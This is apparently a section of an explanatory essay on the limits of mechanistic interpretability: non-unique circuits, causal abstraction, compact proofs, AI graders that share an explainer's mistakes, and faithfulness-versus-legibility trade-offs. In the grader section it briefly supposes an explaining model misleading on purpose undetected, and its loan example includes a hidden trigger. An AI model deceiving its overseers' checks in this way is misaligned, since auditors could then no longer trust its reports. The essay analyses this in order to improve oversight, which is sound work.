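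Hilton's institute has a more demanding goal. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to follow a model's training, record the structure it acquires, and use that to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. The estimate should work even if researchers have never seen such a failure. Testing alone can't do this well, because if a model fails on one prompt in a million, a million random prompts have a 37% chance of producing no failures. By this standard, a label for nearly every neuron is at most a starting point, because the labels don't give the probability of a failure.

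## Can anyone prove that a map is accurate?

Tests can make a map more credible, but nobody has a guarantee that a map of a large language model holds for every prompt. Several incompatible maps may fit the same model equally well, checking a map against every prompt would take too long, and an AI that grades a map may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote it.

### Six gates, sixteen working circuits

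*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a network of six logic gates, small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1.

| Gate | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | The second input |
| 2 and 3 | The first input |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if the inputs differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | Always 0 |

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of gates output 1, and 0 otherwise. Gates 2 and 3 cancel out, as do gates 4 and 5, so the network's output always equals the second input.

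To find a circuit, a researcher keeps some of the gates, sets the rest to 0, and checks whether the output is still right. Gate 1 passes this test alone, and so do gates 2 and 4 together. If the inputs are 1 and 0, for example, gates 2 and 4 both output 1. That is an even number of ones, so the output is 0, the same as the second input. The two circuits share no gates and use different algorithms. Gate 1 copies the second input, while gates 2 and 4 work out whether the inputs differ and combine the answer with the first input.

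Sixteen of the 64 possible selections of gates give the right output for all four pairs of inputs. More test data cannot narrow down the 16, because there are no other inputs to test. Switching off single gates in the full network doesn't identify one of the small circuits either, since switching off any one of gates 1 to 5 causes mistakes.

This network is artificial, but Méloux and colleagues cite exhaustive studies of toy neural networks that also found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. They expect the problem to be common, because large networks often contain several pathways that could each produce a behaviour alone.

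Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much circuit explanations of a real model, GPT-2 small, depend on the analyst's choices. Using the "Mary and John" task, Mahale varied seven choices, such as what to put in place of a removed part and how to measure the effect, and took every option from published software. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Pairs of analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to many parts in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, attributed it to a few parts in the late layers.

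Two circuits typically shared only 4% of their connections. This may overstate their differences, because a circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of 0.1% by this measure. A fairer comparison, of which layers dominate in circuits of equal size, gave a disagreement rate of 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain some information about the model, but two competent analysts would often contradict each other. The study covers one small, old model and one task, and more than half of the planned analyses found no circuit that met the criteria.

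### A translation that can fit almost anything

To show that a network implements a particular algorithm, researchers commonly use a standard called causal abstraction, which requires a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. For the "Mary and John" task, the algorithm might store whether the person mentioned first is the one giving, and use this to choose a name. A researcher uses the translation to find this value in the network's activations, replaces it with the value from another sentence, and checks whether the network now gives the name the algorithm would. The score is the share of swaps for which the two agree.

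Most studies allow only linear translations, which can do little more than rotate the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this limit, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, given fairly mild assumptions. The most important are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the exact input, and that each possible output can be reached from some activation at every layer.

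The translation can then work like a large lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation and looks up the value the algorithm would have at that step. After a swap, it outputs an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. A researcher would then attribute the algorithm to the network, even though the translation supplied it.

This also happens in practice. With a flexible translation, the algorithm for choosing a name scored 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. One of these models began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible translation scored nearly 100% at every stage of its training. Linear translations scored close to 100% only once the model was fully trained, so in this case allowing only linear translations made the test informative again.

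Sutter and colleagues describe the translation in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The translations in their experiments did work on held-out examples, but these came from the same dataset. In a simpler task, one of the three algorithms they tried didn't fit, scoring about 50% with every kind of translation. They attribute this to a translation network that was too small.

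### What could narrow the choice

One reply is to keep the linear limit and defend it as a fact about language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. Some small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols do, however, and Sutter and colleagues cite what they consider strong evidence that neural networks represent some concepts non-linearly. The limit seems a reasonable working assumption, but results that rely on it may not hold if it is false.

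Readers often cannot tell what a result assumes. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They want researchers to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false.

Preferring the smallest circuit would mean choosing gate 1, because it is the only gate that works alone. But the smallest circuit can still lead to wrong predictions about the full network. Someone who believed that only gate 1 mattered would expect switching off gate 2 to change nothing, but doing so causes the full network to make mistakes.

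Another reply is that the right explanation depends on what it is for. Méloux and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which questions an explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. For someone who only wants to predict the output of the six gates, all 16 selections are equally good. For someone who also wants to know what happens when a gate fails, only two of them work, gates 1 to 5 alone and gates 1 to 5 with the idle gate 6. The extra question rules out the other 14 selections, but the remaining explanation is longer than "gate 1 copies the second input".

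Researchers can also ask whether different methods arrive at equivalent explanations, without assuming that any one explanation is true. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests that this question is easier to answer. Mahale's results suggest that different methods often arrive at explanations that aren't equivalent for circuits in GPT-2 small.

### 10^5000 prompts

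Suppose that everyone agreed on one map and wanted to check it against every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of prompts that are 1,000 tokens long is:

$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = (10^5)^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$$

A computer that had checked a billion billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10^36 of them.

A fixed network with a limit on the length of its input has a finite number of possible inputs and finishes its calculation for each, so in principle running them all would answer any question about its outputs. For a single answer from a language model, the obstacle is the number of inputs. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, doesn't directly apply to a network of this kind. According to the theorem, no general method can examine any computer program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour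 has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This leaves open whether a developer can prove something about one particular model. The theorem is more relevant to an AI agent with unlimited time and memory, which could behave like an arbitrary program.

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once if they are close together. Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to prove that the outputs of an image model and a circuit taken from it stay within a set distance of each other for every small change to a chosen picture. Circuits found by ordinary sampling failed this test even for tiny changes. The guarantee covers only pictures close to the chosen ones. It is also less clear what would count as a small change to a prompt, since replacing one word can reverse its meaning.

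### Finding the right circuit is hard too

A network of only 300 neurons has about 2 × 10^90 subsets, so trying them all to find the best circuit is impossible. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studied whether a cleverer search could avoid trying them all, in networks made up only of MLP layers.

Finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on a single input is NP-complete. No known method can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A researcher can easily check a proposed circuit on one input by running it. If the circuit has to work on all inputs, the problem is in an even harder class, and checking a proposal is also difficult, because any untested input might be an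 exception. Using a shallow network or accepting a circuit that is only approximately the smallest doesn't remove the difficulty in general.

Some weaker requests are easy to meet, such as finding a circuit that works on a given input and contains at least one neuron it needs. A researcher can put the neurons in any order and imagine removing them one by one. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a single neuron breaks the circuit. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 20 tests, even for a million neurons. However, most of the neurons left in the circuit may be unnecessary.

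Adolfi and colleagues think popular tools, which remove parts one at a time when doing so has little effect, tend to find circuits like this. That would help explain why the results vary so much with the settings, as they did for Mahale. Neurons that fire on one set of inputs and not on another are also easy to find, and this is close to what a label describes.

These results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The single-input version of the problem can also be converted into a standard logic problem, which existing programs often solve well in practice. A more capable explaining model might therefore find better circuits, but its capability alone would not guarantee that a circuit was the smallest possible or worked on every input.

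### Proofs that use an explanation

An explanation of how a model works can shorten a proof about it by showing that one argument covers many inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with 151 tiny transformers. Each had one attention layer and no MLP layers, and had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers could run all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs, so they could compare the accuracy their shorter proofs guaranteed with the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

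They first worked out how the models do the task. A model gives more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies the number that receives the most attention. They then used the structure of the network to prove that correct answers on some inputs guarantee correct answers on others. For example, if the model picks 50 whenever the input contains 50, ends in 7 and has only one other value, either 12 or 30, it must also pick 50 when 12 and 30 appear together, as in (50, 12, 30, 7). The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers.

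| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also avoid checking combinations of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third relies more heavily on the explanation of attention and assumes the worst about whatever that explanation leaves out. The models are equally accurate in all three rows, and only the accuracy that each proof can guarantee changes.

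Researchers can also use the guarantee to grade explanations. Among proofs of the same kind, Gross and colleagues found that explanations that matched the model more closely led to higher guaranteed accuracy. A plausible but false explanation would not help, because the proof has to allow for everything the model does differently.

The main obstacle was that small errors could accumulate. A model's attention scores come from multiplying several tables of numbers together. The researchers could replace each table with a much simpler one that introduced only a small error. In the real models, these errors mostly stayed small when combined, but the researchers had no short proof that they had to. When the researchers assumed the worst possible combination, the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

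A simplified example shows why this gets worse in larger models. Suppose 100 parts of a model each add an unexplained +0.01 or −0.01 to a score, and the model makes a mistake if the total reaches 0.5. If the signs are random, the total is typically around 0.1 and almost never reaches 0.5. But a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a total of 1, so it cannot rule out a mistake.

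In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a model with an MLP layer. The model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 59. They found that its neurons act like the narrow rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve, and used this to put an upper bound on the layer's error without running every input. This is progress, because earlier work had treated the MLP layer as a black box, but the model is tiny compared with a language model.

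Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why their small errors don't build up. They suggest settling for arguments about what happens typically instead of in the worst case. Hilton's institute, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has a related aim. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes that aim as a form of verification that uses a mathematical explanation instead of one in ordinary language.

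Proofs of performance make it less important for an explanation to be unique. If two different explanations both lead to valid proofs that a model is at least 95% accurate, a developer can use either. However, a proof needs an exact definition of success. "Picks the largest number" is easy to define mathematically, but nobody has a comparable definition of "does not deceive the user".

### When the grader makes the same mistakes

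Without a proof, developers often rely on one AI model to write explanations and another to grade them. This helps less if the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose an explaining model writes 1,000 explanations, of which 200 are false. A grader accepts all the true ones and 10% of the false ones. If its mistakes are independent of the explaining model's, it accepts 820 explanations, of which 20 (2.4%) are false. If three independent graders all had to accept an explanation, 0.2 false explanations would get through on average.

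Now suppose that half of the false explanations come from a misconception that the graders share, so they accept all 100 of these. They still catch 90% of the others. One grader now accepts 910 explanations, of which 110 (12%) are false. Adding two more graders hardly helps:

| False explanations accepted | One grader | Three graders who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 20 | 0.2 |
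| Half of the falsehoods come from a shared misconception | 110 | 100.1 |

The grader with the shared misconception approves 91% of the explanations, and the independent grader approves 82%. Someone who saw only these rates would think the explanations were better in the worse case.

Haklay and colleagues' study of agents shows how this could happen, because both Claude, the explaining model, and GPT-5, the grader, could recall parts of a published analysis. If a published description is wrong, two models that recall it may agree on the error. Using models from different companies probably reduces the overlap in what they recall, but didn't eliminate it here. An explaining model might also mislead on purpose, and a grader with similar training might not detect it.

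Evidence from outside this loop is therefore valuable. Interventions provide it because their results depend on the subject model's behaviour, not on the explaining model's output or the grader's rating. The prediction of "Sacramento" in the Dallas experiment could have failed even if every grader had rated the explanation highly. But a successful prediction supports only the part of the explanation it came from, and only on the inputs tested. Someone also has to choose the intervention, and Mahale's results show how much such choices can matter. If an AI chooses it, the same error can affect both the choice and the explanation.

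Formal proofs are a stronger check where they are possible, because a simple program can verify each step regardless of which model wrote the proof. People still have to make sure the proof is about the property they care about.

Researchers can estimate how often an explaining model is right by planting a known answer in the model it studies, such as a secret word or a circuit that follows a written program. If it correctly describes 60 out of 60 planted mechanisms, they can be about 95% confident that its error rate on mechanisms of that kind is below 5%. They can also use planted cases to test the grader, by giving it the explaining model's own false explanations and counting how many it accepts. In the example, the grader would accept 55% of them instead of 10%, which would reveal the shared misconception. Random false explanations would be a poor substitute because they might not contain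 the mistakes the two models share.

These error rates apply to other models only if the planted mechanisms resemble the ones that arise in ordinary training. A mechanism that researchers added through brief extra training may be easier to find than one that developed gradually, and nobody has a list of the gradually developed ones with which to check.

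## Why do more faithful explanations tend to be harder to use?

A list of every weight in a model would be accurate but useless to a reader. Making an explanation readable means leaving things out, which may make it inaccurate. A mathematical version of this argument is correct but proves less than it seems to. Measurements on real models also show a trade-off between accuracy and legibility, although researchers have sometimes improved both together.

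### The mortgage example

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an early version of the argument. Suppose an AI system decides on mortgages by looking at 100 facts about each applicant. It could report all 100 facts and every weight in its network, which would be exact but not much use to the applicant. If it named only the one or two facts that mattered most, the applicant would understand the explanation, but the other facts also contributed, and those one or two alone might have led to a different decision.

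Yampolskiy calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI systems will make such decisions by comparing an explanation to a compressed file, which has to be smaller than the original but keep everything relevant. No method can shorten every file without losing information. For example, there are 1,024 strings of ten 0s and 1s but only 1,023 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one of the 1,024 cannot have a shorter code of its own. By the same counting, fewer than one in 500 strings of any given length can be shortened by ten or more digits.

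This shows that incompressible files exist and that nearly all random files are close to incompressible, but not that a trained model is incompressible. Training picks up regularities that a good explanation can use, as Gross and colleagues' compact proofs did for tiny transformers.

Demanding 100% accuracy also rules out explanations that would be good enough. Suppose the mortgage system approves anyone who scores at least 50 points. An applicant's top two facts are worth 70 points, and the other 98 facts can take away at most 15 in total. The score can't fall below 55, so an explanation that gives only the top two facts leaves out nothing that could have changed the decision.

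Yampolskiy thinks the problem remains if the reader is another AI, because the explanation would still be either inaccurate or tied to the way the first system encodes information. An AI can at least read an explanation that is far too long for a person. But if only an AI can read it, people have to rely on the AI's summary, and the same trade-off applies to that summary.

### Why a shorter program must get something wrong

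In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves a formal version of the argument, treating a model as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs and an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that approximates it. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K(g)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $g$. The choice of programming language matters little for complicated functions, because a translator between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits.

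The error function gives the lowest error that any explanation of at most $k$ bits can achieve:

$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \min_{K(g)\,\le\,k} \mathcal{E}(f,g)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}(f,g)$ is the error of explanation $g$, which can be either the average error over inputs that occur in practice or the worst error on any input. Raising the length limit cannot increase the minimum error, because all the shorter explanations are still available.

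Rao's complexity gap theorem states that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. For example, if the shortest program for a model is 1,000 bits long, a 900-bit explanation must get some input wrong, because otherwise it would be a shorter program for the same model.

The proof is valid, but it does little more than restate the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. It also doesn't show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, or which ones.

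### One rule and 50 exceptions

Suppose a model can receive only 1,000 different loan applications and approves half of them. The rule "approve if income is at least three times the repayments" gives the model's answer for 950 of them and takes 100 bits to write down. The other 50 are exceptions, and each takes about 10 bits to identify among the 1,000 applications, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. A reader who knows that an application is an exception only has to reverse the rule's answer.

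| Explanation | Length in bits | Wrong answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | About 0 | 500 |
| The rule | 100 | 50 |
| The rule and 10 exceptions | 200 | 40 |
| The rule and 25 exceptions | 350 | 25 |
| The rule and 49 exceptions | 590 | 1 |
| The rule and all 50 exceptions | 600 | 0 |

The first 100 bits of the explanation state the rule and reduce the error from 50% to 5%. The next 500 bits list the exceptions and reduce it from 5% to zero. The rule therefore removes 45 times as much error per bit as the exceptions do. Most readers would be happy to stop at the rule, or at least well before the end of the list.

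An incomplete explanation can leave out the most important exception. Suppose 49 of the 50 exceptions are borderline cases, and the other is an application with a certain phrase in the comments box, which the model approves regardless of income. An explanation that lists only the 49 borderline cases is 99.9% accurate but omits the exception an auditor would most want to know about. If the writer picks 40 exceptions at random, there is a 20% chance of omitting that one. If the writer starts with the most common exceptions, it will probably come last, because a hidden trigger is likely to be rare.

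### How far the theorem reaches

An explanation simpler than the model can have an average error of zero, contrary to what Rao argues, because the inputs it gets wrong may never occur. If nobody submits one of the 50 exceptional applications, the 100-bit rule has an average error of zero. Nearly all possible prompts for a language model are gibberish, so an explanation could be wrong about a vast number of them and right about everything people type. But if an attacker is searching for unusual prompts, the worst error matters more than the average.

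The theorem also sets no useful minimum on the size of the error. Rao derives a lower bound from it, but the bound covers only the worst error and equals the smallest possible change to any single output. The bound doesn't increase as the explanation gets shorter. For a model whose outputs vary continuously, such as prices, that change is effectively zero.

This weakens Rao's main policy conclusion, that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error. The proof assumes that the error stops being negligible once a model becomes complex enough, which the bound doesn't show. The conclusion may still be true of some models, but establishing that would require measuring the error.

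Rao overstates a similar claim about random functions. According to Rao, if a function gives random yes-or-no answers, almost any explanation shorter than the full table of answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation that stores three-quarters of the table and answers "no" everywhere else would be wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs. Rao's argument does work for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table, so random functions are still hard to explain briefly.

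Program length is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. A program that plays perfect chess can be very short, since it only has to try every continuation and pick the move with the best guaranteed result. Someone could read this program in a few minutes and still be unable to predict its moves. A phone book contains far more information than the program but is easy to use.

The order of the 50 exceptions doesn't matter, so a clever code could store the list in about 282 bits instead of 500, but people would find it much harder to read. Rao takes Kolmogorov complexity to correspond to the mental effort that understanding requires, whereas Yampolskiy quotes a warning from earlier work that it measures only the amount of information.

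Finally, an explanation of one decision can be much shorter than an explanation of the whole model. Suppose an applicant's score changes by at most 2 points for every £1,000 of income, if nothing else changes. If an applicant scores 60, the explanation "the score is about 60" is accurate to within 4 points for any income within £2,000 of theirs. In general, if the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, a single number is accurate to within $\delta$ for all inputs within a distance $\delta/L$ of the original.

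Rao claims that local explanations stay short for wider regions too. The proof divides the region into small parts and looks up an answer for each one, but doesn't count the bits needed to store those answers. With eight facts about each applicant and a region five times as wide in each direction, there could be $5^8$, or 390,625, parts.

A complete explanation of even one decision can be very long. Yampolskiy's example is a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent had three possible replies on each of 11 turns, the full proof would cover 177,147 lines of play.

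### A price on every feature

The theorem cannot predict how quickly error falls as an explanation of a real model gets longer. In sparse autoencoders and related methods, researchers control this trade-off directly, because the training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\text{loss} = \text{reconstruction error} + \lambda \times \text{penalty for active features}$$

The researchers choose $\lambda$, which works like a price for each active feature. Suppose an activation consists of three features at right angles to one another, with strengths of 5, 2 and 1. Keeping only the strongest leaves a squared error of $2^2 + 1^2$, or 5. If the penalty simply counts the active features, the losses are:

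| Active features | Squared error | Loss at $\lambda = 0.5$ | Loss at $\lambda = 2$ | Loss at $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 7 | **10** |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | **5** | 11 |
| 3 | 0 | **1.5** | 6 | 15 |

The best choice is to keep all three features when the penalty per feature is lowest, but only one when it is highest, even though that leaves more error. The first feature removes far more error than the third, so the curve flattens as features are added, like the one in the loan example.

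*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the graph of the Dallas sentence. The method uses cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and learn to predict the outputs of a model's MLP layers. For a small 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had an average of 88 active features per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 235 features and 21.7%. These are single results from different models, so they don't show how error changes with the number of active features, but they give an idea of the scale. At 235 features per token, a 20-token prompt would have about 4,700 active features, and more than a fifth of the MLP layers' output would still be missing.

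### How much of a model has to stay switched on?

*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) studies ten open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It treats a model's processing of a text as a network of connections, each of which adds something to the running state at one token. A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has about 5 million of these connections for a text of 100 tokens.

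Their method starts at the last token in the last layer and works backwards, repeatedly adding the available connection that makes the largest relative contribution. They then run the model with only the chosen connections and compare its next-token probabilities with those of the full model. The error is the total probability that shifts from some tokens to others. If the full model gives "tea" 70% and "coffee" 30%, and the reduced one gives them 60% and 40%, the error is 0.1.

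The test covered thousands of short passages from Wikipedia. About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the model's most likely next token. With 1%, the reduced model recovered the top 40% to 60% of the probability, and going beyond 60% took roughly 10% of the connections. For the 100-token text, these shares are about 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 connections. Even the smallest set is far too large for a person to read, and it shows which connections matter without explaining what they do.

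The smallest sets also seem to capture the least interesting part of the computation. Kervadec and colleagues found that these sets encode shallow statistics, such as how common each word is. Predictions required more connections when they were uncertain or when the next word was rare. A short explanation is therefore likely to work best on easy predictions, which are probably not the ones an auditor needs explained.

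The curve probably overstates how many connections are necessary. The method chooses connections by the size of their contribution, and searching for the best set might find a smaller one that works equally well.

### Pruning an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs show the trade-off at a scale that people can read. When they replaced an 18-layer model's MLP layers with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in only about half of cases. They chose prompts that the model completed correctly but without much confidence, so the share might be higher on ordinary text.

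The graph for a particular prompt includes error nodes, which have no interpretation and account for what the features miss. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the graph's important nodes comes from features or the words of the prompt rather than from errors. Nodes that the researchers prune from the graph also count as errors.

These are the scores for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, at four levels of pruning:

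| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises completeness by 0.12, while going from 137 to 236 raises it by only 0.04, about a tenth as much per added node. The researchers normally use the setting that gave 55 nodes here, although they note that pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

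That is still too much for most readers, so the researchers group similar nodes by hand. For example, in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for the acronym, so the published diagram shows the three features as a single box.

Ameisen and colleagues chose not to give the simplified diagrams a completeness score, which would measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams account for, because they leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that register that a prompt is a maths problem. Leaving these out is a sensible way to make a diagram readable, but it means that nobody has measured the accuracy of the version most people see, except through experiments on particular steps.

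### Prose that gets worse as it gets more informative

In explanations from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), poor writing is a bigger problem than the number of parts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the quality of the prose declined steadily during training, even as the explanations let the reconstructor rebuild activations more accurately. This didn't surprise them, because training doesn't directly reward good writing. Dingeto's tests suggest that words such as "the" and "of", which help people follow a sentence, may do little for the reconstructor.

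Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had a model rewrite the explanations, either to make them coherent or to summarise them in two or three sentences. Both rewrites substantially lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE), whereas a plain paraphrase did not, and the loss may have grown later in training.

This doesn't show that clear writing is itself less accurate, because the coherent versions lost information by leaving out contradictory claims, and the summaries by leaving out detail. Contradictions may be useful to the reconstructor. For example, when an NLA gave three different wrong names for the performer Di'Jonn Grizzell, the three guesses together might have indicated more about the real name than any one of them. An editor who wanted a coherent text would keep only one, and the reader couldn't tell that it was a guess.

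### Do fuller explanations help people?

Counts of bits, features and nodes are only proxies for legibility. To measure it directly, researchers have to give people explanations and test what they can do with them.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model was a formula that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added the results. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions.

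The two versions made the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, and each formula described its model exactly. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how much the participants had to read, not from how accurate the explanation was.

Participants guessed each of the model's predictions before seeing it. People who saw the two-fact formula made the best guesses. People who saw the eight-fact formula made the worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned to compare the eight-fact group with people who saw no formula, but the result was the same in both experiments for which they report this comparison in detail. So a complete and accurate explanation with only eight facts was less useful for predicting the model's output than a handful of examples.

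The formulas also didn't help people notice mistakes. The researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. Participants who could see the formula, and could have noticed this, corrected the prediction less than those who couldn't.

Information overload seems to be the reason. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw its formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than those who saw the formula in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. This suggests that people had been studying the formula instead of the apartment.

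An explanation can make a model easier to predict without improving the decisions people make with it. On typical apartments, people followed the shorter formula's predictions no more closely than those of the eight-fact model without a formula, although following the shorter formula more closely would have improved their estimates.

The participants were members of the public who did the task online for a small payment, and the models were far simpler than a neural network. A trained auditor with a week to spend could handle more than eight numbers. The study is good evidence that a fuller explanation can make people's judgements worse, but it provides little evidence about the length of explanation an expert could use.

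### Moving along the curve, or moving the curve

Pruning a graph from 137 nodes to 55 makes it easier to read but less complete. A better set of concepts can reduce this tradeoff by making an explanation of the same length more accurate.

In the loan example, suppose that 30 of the 50 exceptions are seasonal workers, for whom the model uses yearly instead of monthly income. Stating this as a second rule takes 40 bits. With both rules and the other 20 exceptions, the complete explanation is 340 bits long instead of 600. If the old explanation had to fit into 340 bits, it could list only 24 exceptions and would get 26 applications wrong.

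This is compatible with the complexity gap theorem, which applies only to explanations shorter than the shortest program for the model. The list of 50 exceptions was longer than that program. Explanations of real models are probably also much longer than the shortest possible, so the theorem allows them to be made both much shorter and more accurate.

However, the second rule helps only a reader who knows what a seasonal worker is. Yampolskiy similarly argues that adults explaining something to children have to use ideas the child already has. If a model relies on a concept that has no ordinary name, readers have to learn the concept before they can use the shorter explanation, and a count of bits or nodes doesn't include that effort.

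Ameisen and colleagues found such a shift when they made their dictionaries larger. Reconstruction error fell without an increase in the number of active features, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku both fell. The features also scored better on two automated measures of interpretability. The full dictionary grew to 30 million features, but the part that someone needs for a single prompt became shorter and more accurate.

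For NLAs, a small change to the training had a similar effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues originally applied a logarithm to the verbaliser's reward. When they removed it in informal experiments, the explanations were substantially better written and more coherent at the same FVE, though training was slower and scores on some tests fell slightly. At least part of the bad prose therefore came from the training method and wasn't necessary for accuracy.

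Developers can also train a model to be easier to explain. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) reports a user study in which participants needed an average of 8.00 steps to complete a task using explanations of such a model, compared with 11.45 for a normally trained model.

Better scores need checking because they may not measure what has got worse. Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders, in which one feature can contribute to many later layers, with a version that has separate features for each layer. The cross-layer version gave simpler graphs, with an average path from input to output of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 for one prompt about capital cities. On another prompt, a strict score that credits only paths free of error nodes was 0.61 instead of 0.37.

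Part of this gain came from merging steps that the model may take separately. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the layer-by-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read and mostly removes repetition. But in the layer-by-layer graph, some of the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, after which the two sets of features reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the model works that way, the simpler graph is less faithful, even though it scores better.

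## Can the trade-off be eased?

Developers who want explanations that are both accurate and readable can change the subject model or explain only a small part of what it does. They can also leave the full explanation to another AI system and read only that system's answers.

### Keeping chosen facts readable

Dingeto's remedy for the false details in explanations from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) is to train the subject model to keep chosen facts readable in its activations. The method, called RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers, or heads, to one of the model's layers during training. Each head has to predict a fact about the text from the activation, such as whether a certain word appeared recently. The model then trains on a combined loss:

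$$\text{loss} = \text{error in predicting text} + w \times \text{error of the heads}$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the heads count. The heads are linear, so the model can help them only by storing the facts in a simple form.

Dingeto first tried this on the artificial stories. An NLA for a RECAP model correctly put Mia in the forest with a compass, instead of at the market with a mirror. In all five runs, the new NLAs got the chosen facts right almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The model's prediction error rose by 0.001 nats, so it typically gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability.

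Predictions worsened more on Pythia-160M. Keeping 64 chosen words readable increased the loss by about 0.010 nats (1% less probability on the correct next token), which was too small to distinguish from zero. A newly trained probe could then detect the words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in the ordinary model. Keeping 512 words readable increased the loss by 0.14 to 0.20 nats (13% to 18% less probability). Each of Pythia-160M's activations contains only 768 numbers, so a larger model might have room for more words.

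The NLA's text mentioned only 29% of the words that were present. Between 44% and 46% of the words it mentioned were correct, up from about 6% without RECAP. A probe that also found 29% of the words present was right about 80% of the time. Dingeto tried a larger reconstructor and a direct reward for truth, but neither closed the gap.

RECAP may therefore be most useful for checking an NLA's claims. With RECAP, a probe separated true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, even when an adversary chose the false words that scored best on reconstruction. Without RECAP, the probe's AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

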